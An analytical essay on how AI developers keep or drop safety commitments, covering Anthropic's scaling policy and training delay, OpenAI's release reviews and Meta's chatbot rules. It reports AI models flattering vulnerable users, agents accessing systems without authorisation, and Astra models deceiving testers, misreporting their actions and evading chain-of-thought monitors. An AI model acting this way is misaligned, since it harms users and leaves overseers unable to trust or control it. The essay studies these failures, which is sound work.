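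Anthropic's policy ruled out a launch without the safeguards, so safety staff had a claim on resources that did not depend on how well they lobbied. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy an "internal forcing function" and credits it with better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, which were part of the stricter safeguards it switched on in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the filters exist, and the company could not have pointed to a similar result if its promise had been as vague as OpenAI's.

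On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be unclear in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish there are more powerful models. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards for future models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. An executive also told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

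The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces hard commitments with public goals, on which the company grades itself, and with risk reports every three to six months.

The argument about competitors is stronger when many teams are racing than when there are only two. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability each choose half of full safety (with µ = 1 and *e* = 1), and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Suppose one team binds itself to full safety and the other believes it. The rival can then be more cautious, because it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2 at safety level *s*. Its best choice is the *s* that maximises *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12 per cent. With five teams, one team's promise lowers the chance of disaster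 only from 80 to about 75 per cent, because the other four still have to race each other, and the team that made the promise will almost certainly lose.

| | Nobody makes a promise | One team promises full safety |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams: chance of disaster | 50% | 12% |
| Two teams: promising team's chance of winning | 50% | 33% |
| Five teams: chance of disaster | 80% | About 75% |
| Five teams: promising team's chance of winning | 20% | Almost nil |

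Anthropic has at least three strong rivals, so its position is closer to the five-team case. But the calculation leaves out Anthropic's hope that its promise would persuade others to make similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar policies within months.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked Anthropic for saying openly that it would not keep its promise. He still thought the company had broken its word to people who had relied on it and made it harder for AI developers to trust one another. He wrote on 1 April 2026 that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

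### Six weeks that nobody required

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic says it has moved more than 100 staff from building capabilities to alignment and security.

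This seems to have interfered little with Anthropic's business plans. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thought the 14-day wait mattered more, and would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Investors don't seem to have minded either, because Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that afternoon, which may explain some of the rise.

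Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, also pointed out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay among the risks to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A month later, the company presented the same decision to the public as leadership on safety. The blog added that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would be able to check the new one. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about temporary slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry.

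Harsher criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people eventually signed it, according to the center's *AISN #86*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that they also accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. Not all the signatories were neutral observers, since they included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

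Some evidence supports the charge about lobbying. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have overridden state rules on reporting risks and incidents. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should leave states free to go further. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the staff who drafted the bill may have had different priorities.

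Amodei had already answered one critic, the policy lawyer Nathan Calvin, with a list of costly choices that included holding back a model called Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the withdrawn promise to pause (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A forecaster who read only one of these lists would think the company cautious or reckless, depending on which list it was.

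Both lists make sense if Anthropic thinks it can make AI safer only by staying among the leaders. It would then drop a promise that might force it out of the race, and accept a delay short enough to keep its place. The single-agent model therefore fits Anthropic's two decisions quite well, and much better than it fits OpenAI's 20 per cent promise. A likely reason is that a few people control Anthropic, and those who explained its decisions could also change the training schedule.

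### Questions to ask of a promise

One way to predict whether a company will keep a promise is to look at who must give up resources for it. The 20 per cent of compute that OpenAI promised for safety work would have come from other teams, whose work its executives also had to support. Every quarter, those teams had a reason to ask for it back. A promise is more likely to be kept if the people who make it are also the ones who lose resources, or if the company hands over the resources at the start, for example by giving a safety team its own chips.

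How people will measure the result also matters. OpenAI could have promised a named team a set number of hours on its newest GPUs each quarter and published the totals. Anthropic could have announced the November training date before postponing it. Thresholds are harder to fix in advance, as Anthropic found with biology, so a company whose promise depends on one should state what happens if the tests are inconclusive.

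Enforcement is weak at both companies. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to publish a safety framework, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply, and Calvin says it places no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. Securities law may be more effective in one narrow respect. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic really did postpone something. Employees are often the only people who can see that a company is breaking a promise, but until May 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that meant they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

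The last thing to find out is who can amend the promise and whether outsiders will hear about the change. Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, and it issued three more versions in the three months after February 2026. But it announced the February version in a public post on the day it took effect, and news outlets reported that the company had dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI never amended the 20 per cent promise, and the public did not learn how little compute the team had received until after the team's leaders resigned.

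## Who can stop a model release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask for computing power every quarter, and the executives who controlled the budget could refuse without breaking any rule. The people who test new models seem better protected, because OpenAI has said publicly that a model must pass certain tests before release. How much that helps them depends on whether they have the right to block a release or are only consulted, and on which kinds of evidence count.

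Four cases between 2022 and 2026 turned out differently. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public before the reviewers responsible for it had seen it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, sent another model to those reviewers although, by her account, Sam Altman had told her it didn't need review. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that some of its testers disliked. In September 2026 it shelved a flagship model it had planned to launch that October.

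### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who signed the 2023 staff letter, raised the episode when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to the news site NeuronFeed. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety process before it had models that were.

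Microsoft had access to the model and its own search engine to put it in, so it could start a test without asking the safety board or needing anyone to overrule it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, told The New York Times in 2024 that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it heard about the tests. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that they had.

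OpenAI's directors learned about the India test by accident. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had brought it up at the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

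In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters reports that Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a later model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, an executive and lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model for review. Hagey had described a matching episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Futurism's *Under Oath* presents the claim as perhaps the most striking in Murati's deposition because of what it suggests about Altman's honesty, though he may instead have misunderstood the lawyers.

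For a forecaster, it matters more that the review depended on one executive's decision to check. The safety board had a formal right to block models, but other people decided which ones it reviewed. Google's ethics reviewers had the same weakness, since most product teams could choose whether to submit their work. Even a panel that would stop nine in ten of the dangerous models it reviews will stop fewer than seven in ten overall if a quarter of them never reach it.

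### The update called HH

In April 2025 most ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated several times since its launch the year before. Two detailed accounts describe that month's update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was published a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

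OpenAI makes such an update by training an existing model further. Engineers first show it examples of ideal answers. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the engineers' scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

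For the April update, engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing how they responded. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

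The product team cared a great deal about whether people came back to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, joined from the consumer technology industry in 2022, and early the next year OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used the chatbot. Turley said this was controversial because researchers asked why usage mattered. By 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

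HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off because its replies were too geared towards prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's *sycophancy*, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

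OpenAI released HH anyway, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it on Friday 25 April, when Altman announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's "intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. One of them asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

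The previous version, a late-March update known as GG, was sycophantic too, as Altman acknowledged when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

This second decision probably affected more people than the first. HH was the default model for only a few days, whereas GG had been the default for about a month before it and became the default again afterwards. OpenAI did not introduce GPT-5, a new default that flattered users less, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can say how many crises a different version would have prevented, but HH was not available long enough to account for most of them.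 Neither account describes any reviewer trying to block the return to GG.

### Evidence that could block a launch

OpenAI explained afterwards what part each kind of evidence had played in its release review:

| Check | What it looked for | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help that a malicious user could get from the model | Could block a launch |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
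| Other automated tests | Skill at mathematics, coding and conversation | Counted for or against |
| A/B test | Whether users liked the model and how they used it | Counted for or against |
| Vibe check | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Advice |

Unlike a failed safety evaluation, Model Behavior's judgement of tone could not stop a launch. HH passed the safety evaluations because they mostly covered people who set out to do harm, while a flattering chatbot is most likely to harm lonely or unwell people who enjoy its answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the release review did not test for it. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

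The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and that some had said the model "felt" slightly off. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said a team had identified sycophancy by name. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague, and members of the team had a reason to make it sound precise. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack and the people deciding on the launch received only a summary. The warning would then have lost its most useful detail before it reached them, as General Motors' recall proposal did.

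OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and the "subjective flags" of a few experts, and that it went ahead with the release because users who had tried the model liked it. People enjoy flattery, so an A/B test gives little reassurance that a model is not flattering them, and the evidence for release was weaker than this account makes it sound.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 updates are badly sycophantic, and that testers are uneasy about 70 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. They will be uneasy about 70 sycophantic updates and 180 others, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 28 per cent chance of being sycophantic. Now suppose that 80 per cent of sycophantic updates do well in the A/B test, compared with 50 per cent of the others, and that the two checks are otherwise independent. Of the updates that make testers uneasy, 56 sycophantic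 ones and 90 others will do well in the A/B test, so an update that does both has a 38 per cent chance of being sycophantic. Someone who already had the testers' warning should therefore have become more worried when HH won the A/B test.

OpenAI also thinks several changes may have combined badly. Engineers had altered how the model learned from user feedback, how it used its memory of past conversations and how recent its training data was. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

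Three changes can each be harmless alone but teach a model to flatter when combined. Suppose the main training signal takes 10 points off a flattering answer, and each change adds 4. With any one change, a flattering answer still loses 6 points, and with any two it loses 2, so training continues to discourage flattery. With all three, it gains 2 points, and the model learns to flatter. Three teams could each test their own change properly and honestly report that it was harmless.

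OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, so a sycophancy test at that stage could have caught the fault. Without one, OpenAI relied on the Model Behavior team, which had only an advisory role, to notice what the separate teams could not.

### What the promise changed

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a release. It said it would do so even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement, and even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let some volunteers try new versions early.

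The promise changed which evidence could stop a launch, but it barely specified who would decide whether the evidence was bad enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company had revised ten days before it released HH, does specify this for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of directors oversees them. So even the company's main safety panel cannot block a release, and it is up to OpenAI's leaders to enforce a "blocking" test on themselves.

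Leaders who make such a rule can also relax it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework objected to OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The objection is fair, but outsiders at least know from the statement what kind of event could weaken the rule.

OpenAI's conduct over the rest of 2025 gave some support to both its defenders and its critics, because it accepted a less popular model for the sake of safety but still rewarded the kind of success that had favoured HH. GPT-5, released in August, flattered users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October Turley told all staff that the company faced the greatest competitive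 pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A harder test came in 2026, when OpenAI's models could work for long periods without supervision. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was also preparing a flagship model, Astra, which it thought might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help.

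OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It would now require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that only days earlier Anthropic had insisted its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

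OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September it said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in staying within its assigned tasks and permissions, and in reporting its actions to users. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

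GPT-6.1 Astra and HH had both improved in a way that customers would notice, and both had acquired a fault along with the improvement. HH was more pleasant to talk to, but it flattered people. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks, an improvement on what Jain called "laziness", but it was more likely to do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI released HH in 2025 despite its fault, but stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Deception, one of the problems that OpenAI had mostly just tracked before the HH affair, helped to stop that launch, as the company had promised.

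There are reasons not to give the promise too much credit. Its most demanding part was that OpenAI would hold back a model based on human judgement even when the numbers looked good. But Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers intend. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) says that researchers had voiced concerns, but nothing suggests that they had to argue against good scores.

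OpenAI was also under much more pressure than in 2025. It had just paused training again after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Under that pressure, OpenAI might well have shelved a deceptive model even if it had never heard of HH.

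A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite other unwelcome evidence about its behaviour. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it because it broke rules less often in other tests. In one simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

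The UK government's AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This was 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to affect it. Jackson recounts that in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, so these results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

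OpenAI has not said who made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain explained it in public, which suggests that the safety staff agreed with it, but does not show that they could have insisted on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI also did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. This omission matters because agents inside OpenAI, not its customers, had caused most of the year's incidents.

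| Decision | Who was consulted | Who could block it | Evidence that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Not the safety board | The safety board on paper | None from the safety board |
| Model that Murati sent for review, 2023 | Kwon, then the safety board | The safety board, once it had the model | Whether the rules required a review |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model Behavior and a sample of users | OpenAI's leaders, using safety tests | Test scores and users' preferences |
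| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety staff and researchers | OpenAI's leaders, using alignment tests as well | Alignment test results |

### Two predictions

People who treat OpenAI as a single agent usually make one of two predictions, and neither fits every case. Cynics expect it to release anything customers will pay for, while people who take its mission seriously expect it to stop when its own experts warn of danger. The cynics would have been right about HH and wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the other group would have been the reverse. Neither prediction helps much with the earlier cases, because Microsoft started the India test, and Altman and Murati, by her account, gave different answers about whether the same model needed a review.

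A more sophisticated cynic could explain the shelving as good business. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test for another month, a greedy company released its model at once because the chance of a costly failure was only 2 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the tests are worth $250 million, more than the $200 million gained by releasing early, so the same company waits. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had good reason to raise its estimate of that chance, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

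But the shelving was bad for business too. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson reports that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. An outsider could have argued in good faith that either launching or delaying was necessary for profit, so assuming that OpenAI wanted profit was not enough to predict its decision.

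The best version of the single-agent model treats OpenAI as an agent that learns from its mistakes. On this view, the company regretted releasing a flattering chatbot and tightened its rules, then did the same after losing control of some AI agents. An outsider who believed the August announcement would have correctly expected the company to hold back a model that failed its alignment tests. But it would have been hard for an outsider to know that the model had failed, because only people inside the company had the scores.

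This version works less well for HH, because OpenAI did not have one belief about the model. The product team had evidence that users loved it, and the Model Behavior team had noticed that it was flattering them. To predict the launch, an outsider needed to know that the company was used to acting on the product team's kind of evidence and not on Model Behavior's. OpenAI published that information a week after the launch, when it explained what had gone wrong.

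### Stopping at the right moment

Several AI developers plan to make powerful AI safe by using each generation of models to help test and control the next, and they intend to pause if the next one looks too dangerous. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that such plans demand an organisational competence that very few companies have. Even if the technical methods work, somebody has to ask at every step whether it is safe to go on, and everyone with power in the company has to be ready to hear that it isn't. He thinks a developer without that readiness is in effect planning to go on even when it is dangerous.

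Arnold gave several reasons why pausing is hard. The signs of danger are subtle, and people are slow to notice things that would force them to abandon a major plan. Careful procedures are annoying, so staff who do not believe in the risk look for ways around them. A manager who halts a project has to find other work for its staff, and people with nothing to do worry about losing their jobs. Researchers who disagree with a pause can also leave and do the same work for a less careful company.

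The launch of HH fits the first of these reasons closely. The sign of danger was a feeling among a few testers that something was off, and it came when the launch was ready and the figures were good. The events of 2026 reflect better on OpenAI, which stopped some of its most valuable training for two weeks and accepted what it called great cost and delays. But it had just discovered that its agents had broken into another company, a much more obvious warning than the testers' feeling.

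Arnold compared AI developers with high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous and complicated work with very few accidents. Arnold found few other convincing examples of such organisations. An American hospital group that tried to imitate them reported a large fall in serious errors, but this took about eight years, and hospitals have the advantage of finding out quickly when they have harmed a patient. Arnold concluded that a developer has to make this kind of competence one of its top three priorities, because a company will set aside its seventh priority whenever it conflicts with something more urgent.

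The number three is a judgement from Arnold's experience as a manager, not a research finding. The comparison may also be too pessimistic. Chip makers routinely employ large teams solely to find faults before a design goes into production, and managers wait for their results because a faulty chip can cost a great deal of money. OpenAI might learn to treat its alignment testers the same way. Chip testers have an advantage, though, because they can usually check a design against an exact specification, and nobody has written one for whether a chatbot is too agreeable.

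Arnold's problem gets worse as release decisions are repeated. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each required a new decision. A company with a 90 per cent chance of holding back each dangerous model has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of releasing at least one of ten.

Jackson concludes that governments should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, since every developer has a strong financial reason to say yes. A regulator would not have to worry about idle staff or lost customers. But it would still have to recognise a fault, which America's car safety regulator failed to do with General Motors' ignition switch, and it would probably depend on the developer for much of its evidence.

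A company can also make stopping easier by making it the default when people are unsure. When Model Behavior had doubts about HH, the launch went ahead because the team could not prove there was a problem. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, by contrast, if an automated monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade a superior first. The rule is fairly easy to follow because a pause usually interrupts one piece of work for a short time. Holding back a flagship model for months because experienced testers felt uneasy about it would be much harder, and OpenAI has not yet had to show that it would do so.

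## Meta, xAI and Anthropic: companies controlled by a few people

When OpenAI prepares a new model, reviewers report on it and the company's leaders decide whether to release it. A company could let the reviewers vote instead. Suppose it has three, and all of them accept that it should release a model if the model is useful and its safeguards suffice, and otherwise hold it back. They vote as follows:

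| | The model is useful | The safeguards suffice | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent. But most reviewers think the model is useful, most think its safeguards suffice, and most oppose releasing it. Together, these majority views contradict the rule that all the reviewers accept. An outsider who knew only the first two would expect a release.

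Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In the earlier example of three departments ranking release options, the company had no most-preferred option because the departments wanted different things. These reviewers all want the same thing, and the difficulty is combining their beliefs.

This difficulty does not arise when one person makes all three judgements. The single-agent model should therefore work best under *founder control*, where one or a few founders have the voting power or standing to overrule everyone else in the company. To predict what Meta, xAI or Anthropic will do, a forecaster might need to know only what the people in control want.

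### Making a group consistent

The dilemma can arise even when everybody agrees on the conclusion. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes an example by the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three employees consider giving up some pay to fund a safety measure. Each will agree if they think the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each doubts a different condition, all three reject the proposal even though a majority accepts every condition.

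Pettit and Christian List, another philosopher, proved in 2002 that replacing majority rule with a different voting rule does not solve the problem. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member an equal say, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

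A company therefore has to relax one of these conditions. It could vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, but it would then release the model against the wishes of two of the three reviewers. The second reviewer would also have a reason to lie, because claiming that the model is useless would defeat the first premise and prevent the release. If the company instead voted only on the release, it would hold the model back without a reason that most of its reviewers accept.

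In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent, with its own beliefs and goals, if its procedures keep its judgements consistent and its members act on them. In *Collective Wisdom*, List contrasts an expert panel, which has a way of reaching a joint judgement, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which has none. On this view, the single-agent model can be literally true of a company. But a forecaster has to know the company's procedure, because the same three opinions can lead to a release under one voting procedure but not another.

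*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the dilemma empirically and rejects the conclusion about group minds. It finds that the dilemma is evidence about the design of institutions, and in particular that majority voting does not meet the standards of rationality we expect of a person. Forecasters don't have to settle this dispute, because on either view they need to find out how a company combines its members' opinions.

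Letting one person decide is the simplest procedure that guarantees consistency, but it gives up equal say entirely. List and Pettit find it the least interesting kind of group agency, because the group's beliefs are just the boss's. It also wastes information. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a boss who is as accurate as each reviewer.

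The dilemma is probably uncommon in practice. If reviewers decided about each premise by tossing a coin, it would arise in 9 per cent of cases with three reviewers and 18 per cent with seven. Colleagues who have read the same test results will agree far more often than chance would predict. A founder's control helps the forecaster mainly because fewer people's opinions matter.

### Zuckerberg's large bets

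According to Webull, a share-trading platform, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all agree. In 2012 he negotiated the $1 billion purchase of Instagram largely by himself, and told his board when the deal was nearly done.

The clearest test of founder control began in October 2021, when Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta and committed it to the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. The share price then fell by more than 70 per cent from its peak. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Anyone predicting Zuckerberg's response from Meta's profits or its investors' wishes would have expected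 him to give way.

Zuckerberg agreed to cut staff and dismissed 11,000 people that November, but he kept spending on the metaverse. The division responsible lost more than $47 billion between 2022 and 2024. A forecaster who believed Zuckerberg's speeches would have predicted his decisions better than one who studied the company's finances.

Meta's spending on AI looks like another of Zuckerberg's bets, but it is weak evidence that his wishes explain what the company does, because Alphabet planned to spend even more in 2026. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data, and put Scale's young chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that Meta projected at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for 2026 and then let almost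 8,000 employees go. Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse is better evidence of his influence, because no large rival matched it.

Alphabet also shows that shareholders can hold most of the votes without running the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority, but for years they let Sundar Pichai run Alphabet. A forecaster at that time would have learned more about Google from Pichai's opinions than from theirs.

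Meta's leaders have also been more consistent in public than Google's were about self-improving AI. In July 2026 Zuckerberg described "personal superintelligence", meaning very powerful AI that anybody can use, as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists his statement among several that week. Wang wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, which fits what his boss had said.

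A founder who controls a company can change its course without anyone else's agreement. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that releasing AI models openly was the way forward. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. In January 2026 the company cut about a tenth of the staff in its metaverse division. A bureaucracy in which many people could block a decision would have taken longer to make either reversal, so its statements from a year earlier would have been a safer guide to what it would do.

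### The rules for Meta's chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It listed the replies that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, reports that the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about living people as long as it said the stories were untrue.

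According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters had pointed out.

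Meta's policy prohibited sexualised role play with children, but its working instructions allowed some of it. This contradiction resembles the discursive dilemma in that each part of the company could defend its own contribution, although no vote produced it. Nobody outside Meta knows how the review went, but a lawyer might have checked whether a reply was legal, and an engineer whether contractors could apply the rule. Having several people sign off can also weaken a review if each assumes that another has read the contentious pages. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, a long-standing critic of Meta, called the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable" in his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*.

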